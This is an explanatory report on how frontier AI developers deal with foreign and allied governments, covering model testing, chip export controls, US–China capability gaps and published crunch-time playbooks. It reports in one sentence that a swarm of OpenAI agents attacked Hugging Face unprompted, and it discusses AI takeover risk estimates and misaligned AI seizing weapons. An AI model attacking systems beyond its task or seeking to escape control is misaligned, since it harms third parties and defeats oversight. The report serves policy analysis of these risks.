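# AI developers' engagement with foreign governments and international safety processes

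## What can an AI developer do in relation to governments other than its own?

The most capable AI models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell them around the world. Officials in London, Brussels, Seoul and Beijing want to know what these companies are building and how dangerous it is, and some of them want to test the models, regulate them or develop equally capable ones. A company can help those officials, ignore them or work against them. This choice matters more as the company gets closer to building AI that could radically disrupt economies and militaries.

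Writers on the subject use "transformative AI" to mean AI that can do most remote-work jobs, including AI research, and so change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some developers think it is close. In *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic wrote that it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, and likened them to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Crunch time is the months or few years just before and during that arrival. A playbook is a published list of goals, steps or conditional plans for a developer during crunch time, such as what to do if a foreign intelligence service steals the company's best model.

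A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Its home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered, and that country's export and security laws bind it. For a US developer, allied governments are those of countries in security partnerships with the United States, such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and EU members.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. More compute generally yields a better model, partly because it allows more experiments. Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two prominent Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever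 holds the weights can run it. American frontier developers keep the weights of their best models closed, so customers can use those models only through an interface the company controls. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them.

### The channels open to a company

A developer has at least seven ways to influence foreign governments, or to influence what reaches them.

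- It can brief officials. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic went to Downing Street to discuss the risks of AI with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister.
- It can give a foreign institute access to a model for testing. An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The British one, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.
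- It can sign voluntary commitments, such as the safety promises that companies first made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.
- It can attend summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, company heads sat down with ministers from more than two dozen countries, China among them.
- It can lobby its own government on trade rules. Anthropic used its essay to ask US policymakers for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips and for action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities.
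- It can join unofficial talks, which diplomats call track 2 when no official negotiators take part. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva the year before.
- It can sell or refuse to sell. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever in the world those companies operate.

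A developer's lobbying of its own government is also relevant, because the effects of some domestic policies, such as a chip rule, fall largely on other countries. Some dealings with foreign governments are compulsory. The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is from.

A developer can let a foreign government test its closed models more closely than the public versions allow. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared a new Chinese model with leading American ones in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). To measure full ability, they tested the American models with system-level safeguards off, although the versions sold to the public have them on. A government can test an open-weight model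 this closely without the developer's help. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and ran them on its own cloud servers. A foreign government that wants an equally close look at a closed American model has to ask the developer.

### Why a company is not a diplomat

A company can make promises only about its own conduct. It cannot promise that the United States will sign a treaty, that Congress will fund inspectors, or that a rival developer will show similar restraint. Negotiating that restraint directly with the rival could violate antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. The Logan Act of 1799 also prohibits private US citizens from negotiating without authority with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. No court has ever convicted anyone under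 it, so its main effect is deterrence. Still, if a developer's talks with Chinese officials go far enough, they will need the US government's approval.

The home government can also restrict what a company sends abroad. US export law covers technology as well as goods, and it counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. It did so in June 2026 for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a step that the law firm Mayer Brown called unprecedented in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A developer may therefore need permission before it lets an allied institute test its model. Secrecy law also bars a company from telling a foreign ministry, without authorisation, what it learns through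 classified work for the US government.

A developer has a commercial interest in most of the choices on the list, and that interest often favors the same choice as the principle the company invokes. Price competition from China is an example. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by UK AISI, includes the cost of having a model attempt a long attack on a simulated computer network. One run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4 Pro, a somewhat weaker model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A rule that keeps chips from Chinese developers would also protect American developers from cheaper rivals. Anthropic defends such rules on grounds of security and safety, and the same essay lists global distribution, meaning whose AI the world economy runs on, among the fronts on which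 democracies must compete.

A company with a stake in the outcome can still be right, but its arguments need support from evidence that does not come from the company. A costly act is also better evidence of conviction than a profitable one, so turning away paying customers counts for more than asking the government to restrain a competitor, which is usually not costly.

### Why other countries matter to a US developer

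AI chips depend on work in several countries. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC uses machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply most of it, and the American firm Micron is the other large supplier. Japanese companies provide much of the remaining equipment and many of the materials.

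China cannot yet replace these suppliers. Anthropic writes that China's chipmakers have no access to EUV machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic wants the controls tightened, so it has a reason to pick figures that make them look effective, but the dependence on Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean firms is not seriously disputed.

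An American ban on selling chipmaking tools to China will have gaps unless the Dutch and Japanese governments enforce similar restrictions on their own firms, so a developer that wants the ban to work has a stake in what those governments decide. Taiwan is an awkward case because the United States sells it arms but does not recognise it as a state, and China claims the island, where the factories that every American frontier developer relies on are located.

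China matters because it has the only large group of developers near the frontier outside the United States. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three frontier champions and China has "a rotating cast of dozens". If that is right, an understanding with one or two Chinese companies would not cover most of the country's developers, so a developer that wants restraint from China would need the Chinese state to take part.

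### How far behind the Chinese models are

In government tests in 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to eight months. Testers usually measure this gap by finding the American model whose scores a Chinese model matches and counting the months between the two release dates. In April CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of about six months. UK AISI, which tested only skill in attacking computer systems, measured a lag of four to seven months for recent open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These results are close to the longer record from Epoch AI, in which Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14.

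In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, placed it above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind only the two newest American models. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, an article from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. The article's headline puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

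The joint British and American test of K3 gave a less dramatic result, at least for cyber skills. UK AISI and CAISI set the model a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a second test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, in 41 attempts, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41 on average. The two institutes called their results preliminary, and cyber skill is only one domain, so K3 may well be closer to the frontier in other work.

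Estimates in percentages make the gap look smaller still. In March 2026 the top American model was 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record. These percentages do not convert into months, and they depend heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's tables, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school mathematics competition problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, which is no real difference. On a harder task, rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%.

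The gap may also be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic argues that firmer American policy could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, but it is lobbying for that policy, and its forecast is mostly outside the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

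Freely downloadable Chinese models lag closed American ones by around half a year, so within months they may be able to do to computer networks what the American models can do today. UK AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the most recent American jumps in capability. Defenders in allied countries can use that time only if they know what is coming, and American developers are often the first to know. A developer nearing transformative AI therefore has to decide whether to tell allied governments what it is building and let them examine it, whether to back controls on chip exports, and whether to work for an international agreement that includes China.

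## What do the published playbooks tell developers to do abroad?

The published playbooks give developers little direct advice on foreign governments. Most tell a company to inform the US government and let it deal with other countries, and several take no position on allies or chip exports. The advice becomes international only in playbooks that assume governments are already alarmed about AI and have years, not months, to act.

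### Three early playbooks, 2022 to 2024

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022) is written for any company or government project on the verge of building extremely powerful AI. Holden Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He assumes that AI able to automate scientific research could arrive this century, that it might develop dangerous aims of its own, and that its builders might be unable to tell whether it had. A builder who moves too fast could then cause a catastrophe, but moving too slowly lets someone less careful build it first.

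Two of Karnofsky's proposals bear directly on foreign governments. The first is selective information sharing. He says a cautious developer should publish safety techniques widely, demonstrate dangerous abilities only to some audiences, and keep weights and code secret. Impressive results can spur less careful developers to race harder, so even a briefing meant as a warning carries that risk.

The second is global monitoring, which would start with companies promising not to build systems that fail a danger test. Newer companies would feel pressure to promise the same, and governments would eventually write the promise into regulation and enforceable treaties. Governments would then look for dangerous projects abroad, much as the United States already watches for nuclear weapons programmes, and could respond with anything from sanctions to cyberattacks or military strikes. Companies would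 contribute mostly by setting an example. Karnofsky did not name China or any ally, and did not discuss chip exports, although the United States had imposed its first sweeping controls on chip sales to China that October.

Samuel Bowman, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, published *The Checklist* in September 2024 as a list of what the company would have to get right. Bowman assumed that transformative AI would probably arrive this decade, in a business and political world not wildly different from that of 2024. *The Checklist* mentions foreign governments almost only as potential thieves of model weights. Bowman expected the weights of a transformative model to be among the most sought-after resources in history, and wanted security good enough to stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. Once transformative AI arrived, Bowman thought, the company should help put the largest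 decisions in the hands of legitimate institutions. Bowman did not specify which institutions, or in which country, and gave no advice on briefing allies, chip exports or talks with China.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, objected to both parts. Greenblatt argued that once AI speeds up AI research more than fivefold, the weights must be secure against the top-priority operations of the most capable states, a higher standard than Bowman's. Greenblatt also wanted a much more specific plan for the handover, because the officials who take over will probably ask the companies what to do. If so, a developer needs a view on foreign affairs even if it expects its government to make every decision.

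Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a project tracking companies' safety practices, offered a more specific plan in *What AI companies should do* (2024). The plan is for responsible companies, meaning those willing to give up some competitiveness for safety without waiting for others to do the same. Such a company would first build AI that can replace top human scientists, then make it trustworthy enough to take over hard decisions, including how to proceed to anything smarter. Stein-Perlman thought this would take five to ten years, longer than any company can expect to hold off its rivals. The company should therefore inform the US government and persuade it to stop anyone from building wildly superhuman AI for a while. It would also use its AI to make this policy easier to carry out, for example by creating benefits for countries that cooperate and ways to enforce the limits on those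 that do not.

Stein-Perlman added that the government should probably limit the weights to "allied projects with excellent security and control". An allied project could be one in an allied country, such as the UK, or another developer that cooperates with the leader. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to be able to put defences against the strongest states in place within about three months, possibly as early as 2027, and suggested a maximum cost of $10 billion upfront and $10 billion a year after that. Stolen weights would also make diplomacy harder, since countries cannot agree to contain a model that has already spread. Stein-Perlman made no recommendation on chip exports or on negotiating with China.

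This plan depends on one government reacting as the company hopes. Officials who learn how powerful the models are could instead merge the companies into a national programme and tell it to go faster.

### Plans graded by political will

Later authors dealt with this uncertainty by writing several plans for different levels of government interest. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, one more than its title lists. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. The plans run from the most political will to the least, with less time for safety work as political will falls.

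- Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years of slow, controlled development.
- In Plan B there is no such cooperation, but the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work.
- In Plan C the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Plan D assumes little support even inside the company, where a small team gets a limited share of the compute.
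- Plan E assumes almost no dedicated effort, so the main task is to increase political will.

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In 2026, Greenblatt gave estimates of about 20% and 45% for situations much like Plans C and D. These are personal judgements, but they show how much Greenblatt expects governments to reduce the risk, which is about a third as high under an international agreement (Plan A) as when a well-meaning company acts alone (Plan C).

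Greenblatt nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A developer that accepts this conclusion will do little abroad. With only a few months to spare, it cannot wait for a treaty, and a small safety team has no standing to brief a foreign ministry.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, also uses letters, setting out Plans A to D for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Plan A is a verified agreement to slow down, chiefly between the United States and China. In Plan B the US government builds a lead of at least a year, uses that time for safety research and sabotages projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones. In Plan C companies race, but those in the lead worry about safety. In Plan D only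 a handful of employees at the leading company worry about it. Marsh expects Plan A to carry at most half the existential risk of Plan B but considers it the least likely of the four.

Marsh's recommendations are for the US government, which should learn what the companies are doing and prepare for a deal with China. The preparations would include a registry of AI chips and a tested way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but cannot train new ones. Marsh is unsure whether chip export controls help. The conversion method matters to developers because unplugging their chips would cut off their main source of revenue, and Marsh expects them to lobby hard against any deal that does so. A developer that wants a deal could help build the method, or at least not lobby against it.

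In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full scenario that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that the scenario's alternatives reuse the plan letters with changed meanings. Anyone who cites "Plan B" or "Plan C" therefore has to name the document.

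| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | Marsh | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, about ten years | Verified US–China agreement | Verified US–China slowdown |
| B | US government secures one to three years | US government builds a lead and spends it on safety, and sabotages holdouts; also called "burn the lead" | US sabotages China's programme to widen its lead |
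| C | Leading company spends a lead of two to nine months | Companies race, with a leader that worries about safety; also called "slowdown" | Leading company spends part of its lead; also called "burn the lead" |
| D | Small team inside a mostly indifferent company | Companies race, with an unconcerned leader | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources for safety |
| Others | E: almost no safety effort | None | C+: domestic regulation; E: under 1% for safety; S: indefinite halt |

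The phrase "burn the lead" is the easiest to misread. Marsh's post uses it for a US government project that may sabotage Chinese rivals, while *AI 2040* uses it for a company that slows down unilaterally. A chief executive who endorses "burning the lead" could mean either.

Allied governments play a minor role in the alternatives. In the *AI 2040* version of Plan B, the US president offers frontier AI to countries that join an American coalition and treats the others as adversaries. In Plan C, the UK, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea press for an agreement that would let them run their own frontier projects. The agreement fails because China insists on checking compliance itself and the United States refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. In both scenarios, the allies deal with the US government rather than with a developer.

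*AI 2040* recommends Plan A but puts its chance at only 3% to 15%, as Hamamoto reports, and all five authors who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely. The authors disagree about how bad the alternatives are. If the leading company spends part of its lead on safety, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20%, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%. A developer that believes the lower figure can reasonably concentrate on its own safety work, but if the risk is 70%, an international agreement is worth pursuing even if it is unlikely.

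### What Plan C asks of a company

Greenblatt and Larsen also drafted a technical roadmap to go with *AI 2040*. The roadmap is the closest thing to a new playbook for developers in 2026. It covers Plan C and assumes that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead of its rivals, American or foreign, and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of takeover, though still inclined to proceed. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows their advice.

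The roadmap's plan abroad is to gain time. Once the company's AI can do useful research, the company should use some of that work to develop the technology that an international agreement would need. One example is an AI inspector that examines another country's data centre and reports only whether it complies, without revealing commercial or military secrets. The company could also help its government stop dangerous models from spreading, and demonstrate risks so that officials will accept greater sacrifices to slow AI development. The roadmap also includes weapons research, on the reasoning that military strength could preserve the lead. It calls this research dangerous, partly because misaligned AI could seize the weapons. Weapons research could also frighten the countries whose agreement the company hopes to get.

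More drastically, the company could stop improving its models and let others overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research, and the sacrifice would show governments that its warnings are sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that any chief executive would do it.

Plan C is possible only if the leading developer is far enough ahead, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The AI Futures Project had expected a gap of three to nine months between leading companies, but when it graded the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, it found the gap was closer to zero to two months. Chinese developers are further behind than that, so an American leader that slowed for half a year would probably be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one caught up. The leader therefore needs restraint from its domestic rivals first, which the US government can require.

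The AI Futures Project moved towards this view in August 2026. According to Hamamoto, the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation and later extend it into international coordination. It argues that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advanced algorithms to copy. The argument is plausible as long as China depends on American work, but a slowdown in the United States would restrain Chinese developers less as they discover more for themselves.

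### What developers proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published three essays in 2026 that together address many of the same topics. *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists export controls on chips among the measures that safety advocates had favoured for keeping options open. The essay deals mainly with US policy because, he wrote, Anthropic is an American company.

By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

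1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
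3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

The steps resemble the lettered plans in reverse, from a company acting alone to an international agreement, although Amodei wrote that they need not happen strictly in that order. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because a foreign government has little reason to believe an American company's promise to go slowly unless someone independent can check that the company is keeping it.

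In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was more definite about China, wanting it to cooperate on safety but remain behind in AI. The November essay's third step is for the US to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had agreed with China, but rejects a complete stop to AI development, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

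Employees of frontier companies made a narrower request in a July 2026 letter. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the number of signatories at 1,224 and points out that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Gizmodo reported in June that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in asking for an international AI watchdog.

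### The answers side by side

In the table below, "silent" means that the author makes no recommendation on the question.

| Document | Written for | Allied governments | Chip export controls | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Any cautious builder, company or state | No special role; share information selectively | Silent | Not named; governments monitor and stop dangerous projects |
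| Bowman, 2024 | Anthropic | Silent | Silent | Silent, apart from defence against theft by states |
| Stein-Perlman, 2024 | Responsible companies | Probably limit weights to well-secured allied projects | Silent | Not named; the US government stops others from going too far |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | People who work on misalignment, especially in companies | Part of the cooperation in Plan A | Not a factor in the grading | Part of the cooperation in Plan A |
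| Marsh | US government | Not among the core priorities | Unsure | Prepare a narrow, verifiable deal now |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | US policymakers | Most countries join after the United States and China | Enforce the existing ones | Verified slowdown |
| Amodei, 2026 | Developers and democratic governments | Common standards and limits on pace | Keep them | US-led safety coordination, with verification |

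The early playbooks were written for companies and don't cover chip exports. The later documents that do are written mainly for governments, which control exports. The playbooks contain almost no advice on direct contact between a developer and an allied government, even though British officials already test frontier models.

It makes sense for the playbooks to route their advice through Washington, which has powers that no company has. But how well this works depends on the government's interest. Marsh wrote that in 2025 only a handful of people in the federal government understood what was going on. A year later the White House has its hotline with China and has issued an accord on superintelligence which, according to Amodei, favours outside evaluators across the industry. That is more political will than Plans C and D assume, but far short of the inspections and training limits in Plan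 A.

A developer that plans only for an indifferent government could therefore be unprepared if the government takes an interest. Verification tools take years to build, and Marsh argues that delay also makes a deal harder to verify, because there are more chips to find and China makes a growing share of its own. A company can work on verification tools without knowing which plan will apply.

### Should a company have a foreign policy at all?

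Many people would object that foreign policy belongs to elected governments. Karpf (2026) comes close to saying this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he asks why the industry should police itself and wants society to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. The same suspicion applies abroad, where a leading company gains from any agreement that keeps its competitors from catching up.

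Another complaint concerns tone. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser notes that Amodei wants China at the negotiating table after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that it measured public opinion, not leaders' decisions. Chinese officials have negotiated with American presidents who used harsher words, so the language may matter more for support at home than for Beijing's willingness to talk.

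One defense of the playbooks is that they leave the largest decisions to governments. Bowman wants legitimate institutions to make them, and a company can take only the first of Amodei's three steps alone. Amodei adds that companies cannot leave the whole problem to others, because the danger depends heavily on how they build AI. Karnofsky says that markets do not reward a company for avoiding a race or for finding evidence that its product is dangerous, so somebody inside has to decide to do these things.

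These answers are convincing for security, outside evaluation and verification research, which leave a government freer to choose. They are less convincing for lobbying. A developer that urges Washington to restrict chip sales to China is asking it to adopt a particular foreign policy, and the developer may profit from that policy. Staying silent would not make the developer neutral, because its choices about sales and testing already affect other countries. However, the developer can give officials its evidence, tell them plainly what it stands to gain, and share the same evidence with those who disagree with it.

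## Should a developer inform allied governments and share access with them?

The playbooks offer little advice on allied governments, so a developer has to weigh the arguments itself. Those arguments depend on what the developer would share. For example, briefing British officials on next year's models carries few of the dangers of giving them a copy of one.

### Four levels of sharing

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) covers what a company could disclose about a large training run while still planning it, including the start and end dates, the compute, a description of the training data, the expected abilities, the data centre's location and security, and the names of the outside testers. For each item, Belfield weighs publishing it against telling only "trusted actors such as home governments". That category comes from the Seoul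 commitments, which mention home governments but not allied ones. However, the commitments introduce home governments with the word "including", so a company may count an ally as a trusted actor too.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should share with a wider network of sister institutes. The two criteria are whether the information is a company's property and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a powerful model. Testing standards raise little concern on either count. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share test results for models already on sale. For unreleased models, Thurnherr would not share test results, model access or weights with the network, and would at most share them one to one with a trusted ally.

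Together these two papers suggest four levels of sharing for a company.

| Level | What the ally gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General briefing on dates, expected abilities and risks | Time to plan and to reserve staff for testing | Competitors learn release dates and costs; officials ignore a vague warning |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what the model can do, for instance which kinds of system it can break into | A leak points attackers to methods that work; the ally has to trust whoever ran the tests |
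| Testing access | The ability to check the developer's claims and try the model on its own systems | Testers' accounts become a target for thieves, who could use the model or distil it |
| Weights | The ability to run, study and alter the model without asking | Nobody can undo a theft, and a thief can remove the safeguards |

The largest increase in access is from testing a model to holding its weights. A developer that gives testing access keeps the model on its own machines, where it can log each request and close the account. It can do neither once the weights are on someone else's computers, which is why Stein-Perlman would allow sharing weights only with well-secured allied projects. The research group Forethought, in a newsletter post on how middle powers can avoid being left behind, suggests an intermediate arrangement in which allies host secure data centres for American developers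 in return for guaranteed access. The weights would then be on allied soil but still under the developer's control, unless the host government seized the data centre.

A company can also vary the detail within a level. For security, Belfield proposes that it tell the public only whether its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell trusted governments exactly which measures it has taken.

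### What allies could do with early notice

Allies can protect their hospitals, banks and power grids better with warning. Belfield points out that notice before training lets police, cyber agencies and testing institutes prepare, and that governments taken by surprise may overreact. The warning is useful only if the ally can act on it before attackers have the same abilities. Downloadable Chinese models are around half a year behind, which gives a health ministry time to install patches but not to replace an ageing computer network. The warning must also be specific, so evaluation results are much more useful for defence than a general briefing. A cyber agency can start work at once on a list of affected products, but it can do little with the news that a forthcoming model is very good at hacking.

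Allies also control steps in the chip supply chain, so an international agreement that capped AI chips would need their help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that gives control to a council. The council starts with only the United States and China, but the drafters expect it to admit states with particular leverage over AI development. A government that has followed the evidence for two years should be able to decide faster than one that first hears it during negotiations.

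A well-informed ally may also drive a harder bargain. Forethought advises middle powers such as the UK, Japan and South Korea to insist on access to frontier AI, and to be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses. The supply-chain argument assumes that well-informed allies will want the same agreement as the developer, but they probably won't unless they benefit from it.

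Officials abroad might also catch what the home government misses, whether because it is not paying attention or because a company has captured it. Belfield explains that training time, compute and the amount of data together roughly predict how capable a model will be. A government that has these figures and the company's own forecast can therefore see when one of them does not fit. An institute in London can do this even if nobody in Washington is interested. But this only helps if the ally is free to speak up. A government that relies on American models and military protection may keep quiet about a problem it finds, and a developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it from a critic.

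An ally that isn't informed is more likely to buy Chinese models or stop cooperating than to start a serious rival project. After the US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted they could depend on the United States. Few of them could build a serious rival, though. Five American technology companies expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to that spending.

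A briefing would not necessarily reassure an allied government. If a minister learns that an American company will soon have a decisive technology and that their own country will not get it, they have more reason to start a national project. Forethought itself lists faster AI development among the possible risks of alerting middle powers to advanced AI. The fear of rival projects is therefore an argument for promising access, but only a weak one for sharing information alone.

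Some promises are also easier to get early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China agreeing to share power whoever wins. Each would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources above a 20% chance of all of it, so both have reason to sign while the outcome is uncertain. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Allies are in a similar position, since they can offer chips and diplomatic support now but may have little to offer later. Such promises are hard to enforce. One of Forethought's ideas is to give allies kill switches that could disable American data centres if the United States cut off their access, but it is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that.

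### The case for telling fewer people

Every additional recipient could leak the information. If each of five governments had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10%. Thurnherr adds that the methods testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities would help criminals do the same, and that companies may stop confiding in an institute that shares too much.

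How much risk an ally adds depends on how secure the developer already is. If Chinese spies are already inside the company, keeping British testers out protects very little. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the June 2026 restrictions with a suspected breach of this kind. But Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that the account had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Neither article blames an allied institute. The risk of a leak is a strong argument against sharing model weights however secure the developer is, because a single theft would be enough to expose them.

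Disclosure could also speed up a race, as Karnofsky feared, or alarm an adversary. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. A leaked briefing showing that an American company was months away from such a system would add to that danger. Yet Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Complete secrecy makes that trust harder to build.

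The objection that a briefing could leak to an adversary applies only if the adversary does not already have the information. Chinese developers read American product announcements and test the products, so they would learn nothing new from a leaked briefing to the Japanese government about models already on sale. When a jump in ability has not been announced, a developer has good reason to brief only a few officials with security clearance.

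The most serious obstacle for an American company is its own government. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Hoefer recounts. Two weeks later the department exempted a list of trusted organisations (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). While such an order is in force, a developer would break the law by giving an unlisted allied institute access to the model.

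According to Hoefer, the government might be restricting models only if they add to what adversaries can already get elsewhere, or it might be restricting any model with a sensitive ability, which would cover nearly every frontier model. Under the second rule, a developer would need permission for almost any test by an ally. Officials have not said which rule they use, and their wishes can change quickly. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American testers had finished (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026), but it had dropped the request by mid-October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

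A request from Washington not to share access is not an order, but a developer that ignores it could lose the government's help against foreign spies, among other things. The objection to sharing therefore depends on whether Washington has made such a request. A general briefing without technical detail will rarely need a licence. For anything more, the developer can ask in advance which allied institutes may receive what, and how soon, so that it is not still negotiating permission when a dangerous model is ready.

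In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should themselves set up secure channels through which close allies tell each other what models can do and how dangerous they are. The British institute already shares pre-release results with CAISI. The channels are part of a wider proposal that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on being able to act later. Winter and Bullock consider such channels the first step in every sensible plan for international coordination, and they warn that secure testing and information-sharing take years to establish.

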